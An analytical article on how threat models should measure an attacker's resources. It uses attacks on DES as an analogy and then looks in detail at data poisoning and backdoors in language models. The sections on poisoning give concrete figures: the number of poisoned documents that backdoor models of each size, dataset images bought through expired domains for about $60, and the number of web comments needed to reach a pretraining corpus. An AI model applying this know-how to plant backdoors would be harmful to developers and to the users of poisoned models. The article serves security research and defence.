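# Measuring attacker resources and cost in machine-learning threat models

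## What a threat model says about an attacker's means

A threat model describes the attacker against which people judge a system's security. Any attacker with enough resources eventually succeeds, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues write in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), and a defence works by raising the attacker's cost. Nobody can therefore say whether a system is secure without specifying the attacker, including how much that attacker can spend.

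In machine learning, the system contains a model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from a programmer's rules. If the model filters spam, the attacker's goal might be to get one advertisement through, or to make the filter so unreliable that its owner switches it off. Knowledge is what the attacker has found out about the filter, such as its algorithm and training data. Access is how the attacker can interact with the filter, whether by sending it mail, inserting messages into the data for its next round of training, or holding a copy of the model file. Resources are amounts, such as the number of messages the attacker can send and how much computing, time and money the attacker has.

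Access and resources are easy to confuse. An attacker who is allowed to send inputs to a model has access, but sending two million of them before the provider closes the account also takes resources. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise earlier threat models under the headings goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Under capabilities they list what an attacker can do (interfere with training, control inputs, observe outputs), but not how much of it. They propose, among other things, that researchers add cost to the description.

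Most of the examples below come from four attacks on models. Data poisoning means placing examples in a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, describe a case where a simple pixel pattern in poisoned training images led a model to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Adversarial examples are inputs, such as pictures or files, that an attacker alters once the model is in use, without interfering with its training. The changes are too slight for a person to notice, but they cause the model to get the input wrong.

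Model extraction means copying all or part of a model by using its answers. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the training data or the algorithm and uses only the interface available to paying customers. The service must allow the attacker enough queries, each an input and its answer, to make the copy. Fine-tuning a released model requires downloading its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which some developers publish. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and no provider can cut off their access.

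### Requirements and budgets

A requirement is how much of a resource an attack needs to succeed, and a budget is how much of that resource a given attacker has. Experiments on models measure requirements but not budgets, because budgets depend on who the attacker is.

An attack is feasible when the attacker has at least as much of each resource as the attack needs. The resource with the smallest ratio of amount available to amount needed runs out first, so it is the binding constraint. A surplus of another resource helps only if the attacker can trade it for what is missing.

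Suppose three attackers are considering an attack that needs 5,000 data points, 10^18 FLOP and two weeks. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, the usual unit of computation. The attack takes two weeks because the attacker has to wait for the target's next round of data collection.

| | Data points | Compute (FLOP) | Time | What stops the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement of the attack | 5,000 | 10^18 | 2 weeks | |
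| Rival firm | 800 | 10^21 | 6 months | Data |
| Student with a laptop | 20,000 | 6 × 10^17 | 10 weeks | Compute |
| Departing contractor | 50,000 | 10^20 | 4 days | Time |

An analyst who counted only data points would correctly dismiss the firm but would raise the alarm over the student and the contractor, neither of whom can carry out the attack. The student's obstacle is the easiest of the three to overcome. The laptop performs about 10^11 operations a second, or 6 × 10^17 over ten weeks, which is short of the 10^18 required. A rented processor a thousand times as fast would finish in under three hours, so the student lacks only the money to rent one for an afternoon. The contractor is short of days and has no similar way to get more.

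Such a table is hard to reduce to one score per attack. Schröder and Breier tried to measure the effort behind a poisoning attack on a model that classifies German road signs. They reported 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, and a hardware load of 9% of a desktop processor plus about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no common scale for steps, seconds and megabytes and concluded that the values need separate interpretation. The attack poisoned half of the training set, but the figures leave out the effort of getting hold of those images. Someone who read only the figures would think that a home computer and seventeen minutes are enough, when for most attackers gaining control over half of somebody else's training data would be by far the main obstacle.

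### Why a measured requirement is an upper bound

An experiment that succeeds with 5,000 data points shows that 5,000 were enough. It does not show that 4,000 would have been too few. Even if the researchers go on to try 4,000 and fail, they have learned something about their own attack, and somebody else's attack may manage with 800. The measured requirement is therefore an upper bound on the smallest amount that would do, for the system on which they measured it. (A different model, or one with better defences, may need more.)

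An attack is feasible if the attacker's budget covers every measured requirement. A budget that falls short rules out only the known attack, since another method might achieve the same goal with fewer resources. The rival firm in the table, for example, would become a threat if someone published a method that needs 800 data points.

Cryptographers, who have faced this problem for longer, call the least effort needed to break a system its work factor. They can almost never establish it for ciphers in practical use. According to Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone (1996), in *Block Ciphers*, the best available measure of a practical cipher's security is, with few exceptions, the effort required by the best known attack. That figure can fall whenever someone finds a better attack.

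A better attack can also be a simple one. *Cracking DES* (1998), a book by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that campaigns on privacy and encryption, cites a study of police investigators who came across encrypted files. They mostly got the contents without breaking the encryption, for example by asking the suspect for the key or finding another copy on the disk. Apruzzese and colleagues find much the same in machine learning, where the attackers on record tend to use simple tactics and guesswork instead of the sophisticated algorithms in research papers. Even a careful measurement of the resources a sophisticated algorithm needs can therefore overstate what a real attacker needs.

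### Data and computation in the attacks on DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the United States government's standard cipher for unclassified data in 1977. It turns 64-bit blocks of readable text, called plaintext, into ciphertext using a secret 56-bit key, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Two very different attacks on DES show why cryptographers measure an attack's data and computation separately.

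Menezes and colleagues divide the complexity of an attack into data complexity (how many units of input it needs), storage complexity (how much memory) and processing complexity (how many operations). They count data separately because the attacker does not control it, and they call its complexity passive. Someone without the key cannot produce matching pairs of plaintext and ciphertext and has to wait for the key's owner to encrypt data. Processing complexity is active because an attacker with more money can buy more processors and divide the work among them, which shortens the attack although the number of operations stays the same.

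Even the attacker's own costs do not automatically combine into a single figure. *The Full Cost of Cryptanalytic Attacks* opens with the question of whether an algorithm that takes about n steps and n units of memory has an overall cost of n, n² or something else. The usual practice of counting all processors' operations and ignoring memory does not answer this question.

Mitsuru Matsui's linear cryptanalysis uses equations between bits of the plaintext, the ciphertext and the key that hold slightly more or less often than chance would predict. The bias is so small that detecting it takes an enormous number of known plaintexts, meaning blocks for which the attacker has both the readable and the encrypted version. The first form of the attack on DES needed 2^47 known plaintexts, according to *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1993). A year later, *The First Experimental Cryptanalysis of the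 Data Encryption Standard* (Matsui, 1994) reduced this to 2^43, a sixteenth as many, although DES itself had not changed.

Matsui then carried out the attack on twelve computers and recovered the full key in fifty days. The search for the key took ten of those days. Wiener timed an ordinary workstation of the period at 50 microseconds per key, and at that speed, twelve workstations would need about 4,800 years to try half of all the keys. Matsui's machines may well have been faster, but no plausible difference in speed explains a gap that large, so linear cryptanalysis needs far less computation than trying keys one by one.

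The other forty days went to generating the plaintexts and their ciphertexts. This makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice, because an experimenter has the key and can compute the ciphertexts. A real attacker would have to collect 2^43 blocks (close to nine trillion, or about 70 terabytes), all encrypted under one key, and know the plaintext of each. A victim who encrypted a gigabit every second without pause would take six and a half days to produce that much, and few victims in the 1990s encrypted data at that rate.

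By contrast, exhaustive key search needs only one block of known plaintext and its ciphertext, but the attacker must try keys until one encrypts the plaintext to that ciphertext, which takes 2^55 trials on average. Wiener designed a key search machine down to the individual logic gates and estimated that a $1 million version would find a key in 3.5 hours on average, and a $100,000 version in 35 hours. Writing before Matsui's improvement, he considered key search the most practical attack and the analytic attacks of only theoretical interest unless they came to need far fewer plaintexts.

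In July 1998 EFF announced that it had built such a machine for less than $250,000. The machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found the key to a public challenge message after 56 hours, when it had covered about a quarter of all the keys. An average search at that speed would take nearly five days. Large networks of ordinary computers had already publicly broken DES by trying keys, the fastest of them in 39 days. EFF explains in the book that the machine needed 8 bytes of known plaintext and the matching ciphertext, or 16 bytes of ciphertext alone if the attacker could guess what sort of text lay underneath. Almost anyone who intercepts a message can meet that requirement, but no attacker can be sure of getting the data that Matsui's attack needs.

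Neither attack requires less of every resource. Linear cryptanalysis suits an attacker with a large amount of known text and a dozen computers. Key search suits an attacker with a single message and a quarter of a million dollars, and those resources were easier to obtain.

An estimate of the computation an attack needs also depends on the hardware assumed. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the US Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee, in testimony that EFF reprints, that decrypting one DES message had taken 14,000 Pentium-class computers more than four months, and that the FBI obviously had no such resources. EFF's machine won its contest four months later. The number of keys was the same, but the machine used chips that do nothing except test DES keys, and these are far better at it than general-purpose computers. On Wiener's figures, one such chip, at $10.50, did the work of 2,500 workstations.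 Litt had treated the resources one method needed as the resources any method would need. Because processing is active, adding machines shortened the time further, whereas no comparable purchase would have supplied more known plaintexts. In January 1999, according to EFF's *Cracking DES* project page, the same device and nearly 100,000 networked PCs found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

Attacks on machine-learning models divide along similar lines. A poisoner depends on what someone else's data collection picks up, much as Matsui's attacker depends on what the victim encrypts, whereas a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model can write the examples themselves. The same number of data points therefore means something different in the two cases, and it has to be considered alongside the other measures researchers use for an attacker's means: queries, compute, time and skill, and money.

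## Poisoned training data as a share and as a number

Researchers describe the strength of a data-poisoning attacker by the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, or by the poison count, which is the number of examples the attacker controls. If the size of the training set is known, either measure can be calculated from the other. For example, 500 poisoned messages among 100,000 make a rate of 0.5%. But if the set grows to a million messages, an attacker who needs that same rate must place 5,000, while an attacker who needs a fixed count still needs only 500.

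The difference matters most for large language models, which learn to continue text by training on enormous collections of web pages. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of their training, uses billions or trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words), and larger models get more. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter (a number that training adjusts). Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that earlier studies of pretraining assumed an attacker who poisons a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion training tokens takes 12 million tokens, and poisoning one with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens takes 260 million. The poisoned documents in their experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so the attacker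 would need about 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one. If the assumption held, large models would be hard to poison simply because of their size.

### Average error and the poisoning rate

The practice of measuring poisoned data as a share comes from statistics. In 1964 Peter Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a set of measurements when a few come from an unknown, faulty source. In his model, each measurement comes from the good distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε, so the data follow (1 − ε)P + εQ regardless of the number of measurements.

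Michael Kearns and Ming Li brought a similar idea to machine learning in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, an adversary gets to replace each training example with probability β. They showed that no learner can guarantee an average error below e unless β is smaller than e/(1 + e).

A spam filter shows where that limit comes from. Suppose two candidate rules agree on all mail except the messages of one sender, who accounts for 1% of it. A filter with an average error below 1% has to classify that sender's mail correctly. If the attacker fills the whole share β of the training set with wrongly labeled messages from the same sender, honest examples of the sender's mail make up 0.01 × (1 − β) of the set. Right and wrong labels balance when β = 0.01 × (1 − β), or about 0.99%, and no learner can then determine which rule is correct. The attacker needs 990 forgeries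 in a training set of 100,000 messages and 9,900 in a set of a million, because the number of honest examples from the sender grows with the set.

Measuring poisoned data as a share suits results about average error. To damage a model's behaviour on 1% of its inputs, the attacker has to compete with the clean examples of those inputs, which make up about 1% of the training data however large it is.

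Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of general damage in language models. They pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether a fraction ε of the training tokens was corrupt, then compared the models' perplexity on clean text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, where C and a are fitted constants.

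The exponent a determines how much lowering the poisoning rate reduces the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that a should be 2 in a smooth model. A small amount of poison moves the trained parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The error on clean data is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance, and halving the poisoning rate would cut the damage to a quarter. However, the exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and both C and a changed with model size and training length.

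To explain this, Halder and colleagues solved a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the information. The exponent in this model depends on how many clean examples are relevant to each feature of the data. In one worked case, it is 1 when every feature has plenty of clean examples, because these dilute the poison. It is 0.5 when each feature has only a few, because a single poisoned example can outweigh them. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the poisoning rate removes only 29% of the damage. Applying this result to real language models depends on hypotheses that they say they have not yet established.

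If C and a stayed fixed, a given level of damage would require a fixed poisoning rate, so the number of poisoned examples needed would grow in proportion to the training set. C and a vary slightly, so even here the rate is only an approximate guide across models. Halder and colleagues also used higher poisoning rates than studies of targeted attacks do, and they warn that the law may not extend to very small rates.

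### The same 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues studied an attacker with a narrower aim, planting a backdoor. A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary users never type the trigger, so a good backdoor barely changes the model's average quality.

They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and data, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data and trained with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

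The simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after further training. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger and counted an increase above 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase ended above 200 for models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

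At 1,680 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents total 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The older assumption of 0.1% would have overestimated the poisoned data needed for the largest model by a factor of about 620.

The experiment places the "near-constant" requirement between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. If the smallest model needed 110 and the largest 240, the pattern of successes and failures would look the same, so the requirement could increase by up to two and a half times without these results alone showing it. They do rule out a requirement that grows in proportion to the training data, since the largest training set was 43 times the smallest. Measurements during training narrow the range further, because models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after seeing about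 the same number of poisoned documents, especially in the runs with 500 of them.

A more serious complication is that the model and its training set grew together. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset a real dilution of the poison by clean data. The pretraining runs that varied only the amount of data covered just a fourfold range.

### Why clean data did not dilute the backdoor

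The spam example suggests an explanation that does not depend on model size. There, the attacker had to outweigh honest examples about the same sender. Clean documents almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so almost nothing in them counteracts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. Adding another hundred billion tokens without the trigger does not change that. The attacker still needs more than one poisoned document because a model learns an association through repetition.

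Further experiments by Souly and colleagues fit this account. They resumed pretraining of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model with publicly released intermediate versions, using poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar after the same number of poisoned examples, even though the runs at lower rates had by then been trained on far more clean text. In another test, they started from versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean data. The attack needed equally few poisoned batches from all three starting points.

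The number of poisoned examples needed depended on how densely they were packed into training batches. The model's weights are adjusted once per batch, and in the Pythia runs, the more poisoned examples each affected batch held, the more the attack needed in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments, so 250 examples in one batch have less effect than 250 spread across 250 batches. When they used batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the attack needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples at 1,024 per batch. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 250 documents in the gibberish attack, which had a different goal. They expect real attacks to avoid the problem, since documents from the open web end up scattered through the corpus.

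Fine-tuning let the researchers vary the amount of clean data while using the same model. They trained Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed. Success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean examples. This evidence is slightly weaker than it looks because, for every poisoned example, the researchers also included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data most relevant to the backdoor therefore increased with the number of poisoned examples, and only the unrelated, harmless data varied independently.

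A second set of runs does not have this weakness. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, to answer in German after a trigger. The clean examples were questions and answers in English, the same kind of task as the poisoned ones. The attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoning rate needed therefore fell from 5–9% in the smallest set to less than 0.1% in the largest.

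They also fitted formulas to these results. For fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grew extremely slowly with the training set size n, roughly as log log n. In their formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the number needed for 80% success by about a sixth. For the Pythia runs, the best formula did not contain n. Souly and colleagues caution that many formulas fit equally well over the range they tested, so nobody should extrapolate from these to training sets of trillions of tokens.

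The learning rate and the order of the data had a larger effect than the amount of data. The learning rate sets how far each batch moves the weights. Lowering it by a factor of 16 in the GPT-3.5-turbo runs raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. When the Llama model was trained on all the poisoned examples first and clean examples afterwards, the clean examples gradually removed the backdoor, and after about 100,000 of them it had almost disappeared. An outsider who plants documents on the web controls neither the learning rate nor the order.

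### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit that seems at first to contradict a constant count of poisoned examples. It concerns classification, the task of sorting inputs into categories. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the most data-efficient learner can classify it correctly. The conjecture is that with a training set of N examples, some possibly poisoned, no defence can tolerate more than Θ(N/n) poisoned ones, meaning N/n up to a constant factor.

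A simple defence shows where N/n could come from. Suppose a filter needs n = 300 honest examples to classify a certain message, and the training set holds N = 60,000. The defender can divide the set into 200 groups of 300, train a separate filter on each and let the filters vote. A poisoned example can spoil only its own group, so the attacker needs about 100 of them to swing the majority. With 600,000 training examples, the defender has 2,000 groups and the attacker needs about 1,000 poisoned examples. As a share of the training set, the limit is roughly 1/n at any size. Fewer poisoned examples are needed for inputs that take more examples to learn, which is why the conjecture gives each input its own lethal dose.

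So the tolerable number grows with the training set, while Souly and colleagues found that the number needed for an attack does not. The two are compatible because the conjecture limits what the best possible defence could withstand, and ordinary training may fall far short of that limit. Souly and colleagues attacked ordinary training, in which one model learns from all the data at once and no vote isolates the poison. A backdoor that works with 250 documents is within the conjecture's limit as long as N/n is larger than 250.

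The constant count is not evidence for the conjecture either. Testing the conjecture would require finding a defence that withstands more poison than N/n allows, or showing that none can. If both results hold for language models, the gap between the amount of poison ordinary training tolerates and the amount a defence might tolerate widens as training sets grow. This would help defenders, but dividing a pretraining corpus among hundreds of separate models would leave each with a small fraction of the data.

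### What remains after post-training

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers put it through post-training, further rounds of training that teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. An attacker who wants to affect real users needs the backdoor to survive post-training, but the figure of 250 documents was measured on models that had not gone through it.

Souly and colleagues ran a small test of whether their German backdoors survive further training on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate below 30%, and for Pythia a similar treatment brought it close to zero. The correction closely matched the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know about the backdoor could not count on such a match. Still, Souly and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack.

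Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the full sequence with a more ambitious goal. They wanted an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, to run the attacker's chosen command whenever a trigger appeared. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with poisoned data and then gave them three stages of clean post-training. Their measure of success was generous to the attacker. The finished agent tried each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times, and they counted a prompt as a success if at least one try produced the command.

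With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0% in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. None of the roughly 32,000 responses in each run contained the command.

This does not refute the earlier finding. Hu and colleagues report these runs only after post-training had begun. At higher poisoning rates, the agents rarely produced the command straight after pretraining even when the backdoor emerged strongly later, so nobody can say how much the 250 documents had taught the models before clean training covered it up. The documents were also much shorter. The reported rates imply about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contain some 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. By volume of text, the fairer comparison is with the runs that used 2,500 documents, and there too success was between 0% and 1.4%. Length alone does not explain the difference,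 which leaves the harder goal and the post-training. (Hu and colleagues cite the earlier backdoors as having survived post-training, which is not what Souly and colleagues reported.)

Larger amounts of poison did work, but erratically. The table gives Hu and colleagues' results for one type of trigger, a rare string of characters, after the last stage of post-training. Each row is a single training run. The number of documents in the last row is calculated from the poisoning rate.

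| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoning rate | Prompts on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
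| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The success rates do not track either the number of poisoned documents or the poisoning rate. The same 50,000 documents produced success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, and the 20.8% did not come from the model with the highest poisoning rate. Much of this variation is probably chance. When Hu and colleagues repeated the 0.1% poisoning rate on the 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. For the smallest model, one of the three seeds gave 0% even at that rate, so a 0% result from a single run of that model is weak evidence about how much poison an attack needs.

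For the other type of trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, there is firmer evidence that 250 documents are not enough. Attacks on the 4-billion-parameter model had success rates between 87.9% and 96.7% with about 500,000 poisoned documents and 0% with 250. The wording of the documents mattered as much as their number. Writing them in a different style, at the same rate of 0.1%, lowered the average success rate from 92.7% to 3.2%. A poison count therefore applies only to a particular goal, way of writing the poison and point in the model's training. A threat model that quotes the count without these details omits most of what determines it.

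### Clean data that strengthens the poison

So far, clean data has either weakened an attack or had no effect on it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where the attack does not work without clean data.

In their main experiment, they told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German. The copy still answered in English. But when they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. The poison count stayed at 5,000, while the poisoning rate fell from 100% to under 5%.

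Clarke and colleagues checked that longer training was not the cause. Training on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced it at most 4% of the time. They also varied the share of poisoned lists in a fixed set of 30,000. Success peaked at 58.7% with 9,000 poisoned lists (30%) and fell to zero when all 30,000 were poisoned, so success need not rise with either the count or the rate.

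Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that poisoned examples on their own are ambiguous. Each combines a task (continuing a list) with a trigger (the name Michael), and nothing in the examples shows which of the two goes with German. The model tends to attach the behaviour to the task, which is the more prominent feature, so the behaviour does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name resolve the ambiguity. The clean data must be of the same kind, since the effect vanished when the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions.

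They express the idea in a small statistical model. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the fraction of the behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a represents the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task, and c, which is much larger, represents its resistance to linking the behaviour with the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, close to the measured 72%. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. With 100,000 matching clean examples but only 100 poisoned ones, L reaches just 0.06, because clean data cannot make up for too few poisoned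 examples.

The formula could also reconcile these results with those of Souly and colleagues. As matching clean data becomes plentiful, its last term shrinks towards zero and L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends only on the poison count. A web corpus is full of ordinary documents without the trigger, so pretraining may already be in that range. This is a conjecture, because Clarke and colleagues tested fine-tuning of two small language models and a classifier of handwritten digits, but no pretraining, and they call their formula a simplified hypothesis. The formula does not explain why one of their models learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It also does not cover mixtures with very little poison, in which success fell again once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average.

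The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on data the attacker did not write, which makes the attacker's requirement hard to measure. A laboratory that tested the 5,000 poisoned lists by themselves would have seen the attack fail and concluded that it needs more than 5,000. When the poisoned lists were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, the same model began to learn the backdoor from about 500.

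## How much data an attacker can obtain or place

How hard it is for an attacker to get the data points an attack requires depends on where the data has to end up.

Some attacks only require the attacker to collect data. For example, a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model can write the examples, buy them, copy them from public sources or generate them with another model. They can count their examples, discard the bad ones and keep collecting until they have enough, so the amount of data they can obtain depends mostly on time and money. The main exceptions are records that few people hold, such as medical scans.

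A poisoner has to place data in someone else's training set, and usually cannot check whether the victim collected it or filtered it out. The budget is therefore the number of examples that reach that set, which may be hundreds of times smaller than the number the poisoner sends.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues note in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that in a very large literature on poisoning, researchers assume the attacker can already modify the training set and study how much harm follows. They instead examined whether an outsider could get data into a real training set, and at what price.

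### Buying part of a published dataset

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a caption for each image. The publishers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so anyone training a model downloads them from the listed addresses. Some of the domain names in those addresses eventually expire. Whoever buys an expired domain controls what future downloaders receive from every listed address on it.

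The number of images an attacker could control depended on the price of domains. Carlini and colleagues ranked the domains on sale by images per dollar and calculated how many images an attacker could control with a given budget. At prices from July 2023, $60 a year was enough to control at least 0.01% of each dataset they studied. That is about 41,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M and about 75,000 of the 747 million in COYO-700M. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 200,000 images in LAION-400M and 750,000 in COYO-700M. Each further dollar bought fewer images because an attacker would buy the domains with the most images per dollar first.

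Not all of those images would have been useful, because the captions stay fixed in the published list and must suit the attacker's goal. Carlini and colleagues looked for suitable captions on domains that cost $1,000 in total, swapped 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials. When the goal was to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. An attacker could control about 40 times as many images for $60, but those are the cheapest images and their captions may not suit the goal.

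Buying a dataset's expired domains affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted at least ten complete downloads of LAION-400M a month. They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the method and found none.

The $60 figure is from 2023. After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six of the datasets began to include cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if the image changes. The most popular download program added an option to discard any image that doesn't match its hash. This check can also discard harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals. A user who ran the check would lose the other 1.8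 million, many of which websites may only have resized or re-encoded. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes when Carlini and colleagues revised it in 2024. The same purchase could therefore place tens of thousands of an attacker's images in a user's training set, or none if the user runs the check.

### The chance that placed text reaches a training set

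An attacker who doesn't own the page has less control. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, for example, but its volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. Language-model developers train on copies that Wikipedia publishes twice a month, so a malicious edit gets into the training data only if it is still there when the copying process reaches that article. Carlini and colleagues used past records of edits and reversals to estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would end up in the English copy. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

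If an attack needs n documents in the training set, and each attempt has a probability p of getting one there, the attacker needs about n/p attempts. Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor took 250 documents, so with a 6.5% chance per edit, the attacker would need about 3,800 well-timed edits. A program can easily write that many, but making them before Wikipedia limits the account or blocks its address is harder. The estimate doesn't account for those limits and blocks, or for the filters that developers apply to the text after they download it.

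Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, include those filters. Their attacker posts comments on ordinary web pages without knowing which pages a developer will use. They estimate the probability that a comment reaches the training set as a product of three chances:

| Condition | Probability | How Graf and colleagues estimated it |
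|---|---|---|
| The page accepts outside text | 0.034 | Share of 181,857 crawled pages on which they detected comments |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 0.719 | Test comments put in place of real ones in stored copies of pages |
| The page survives filtering | 0.055 | The same copies, run through the filters of an open training dataset |
| All three | 0.0013 | Product of the above |

The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies most of the text in many training sets. Text extraction strips out menus, buttons and page code. The last factor combines several filters from Dolma 3, the open dataset. Of the pages, 28.8% passed rough rules about length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier.

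The result is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%. At 0.13%, getting 250 documents into the training set takes 250/0.0013, or about 190,000 attempted placements. At 0.15% it takes about 170,000. Graf and colleagues put the number between 100,000 and 1 million and consider it achievable with automated commenting. Because 190,000 attempts would place 250 documents only on average, an attacker who stopped there would fall short about half the time. If the attempts were independent, about 210,000 would reach the target 95% of the time. They are not really independent, because one change to a developer's filter could remove all the comments at once.

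Most of the 190,000 pages the attacker tries have no comment section. The attacker would post on about 6,300 of them (250/(0.719 × 0.055)). But a page that shows comments may not accept one from a stranger. In a separate breakdown, Graf and colleagues found forms that work without an account on only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%. Applying that share to the first factor lowers p to 0.03% and raises the number of attempts to about 820,000. This correction is rough because the two counts are inconsistent. The breakdown lists more pages with comments than the main estimate has pages of any kind. Neither calculation includes moderators or spam filters, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that protections on a website's server may make their estimate too high. They posted no comments on live sites, to avoid harming anyone, so nobody has checked the first factor in practice.

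A larger difficulty is the value of n. The comments Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the effect depends on the amount of poisoned text, 250 comments are far too few.

Graf and colleagues also trained their own models on text of this kind to make them favour one company over its rival. The smallest amount they tried was 0.001% of the training tokens. For their largest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens, that is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, the attacker would need to try nearly 8 million pages. With that amount of text, the model preferred the attacker's company in 63.7% of test comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After further training to follow instructions, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage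 points.

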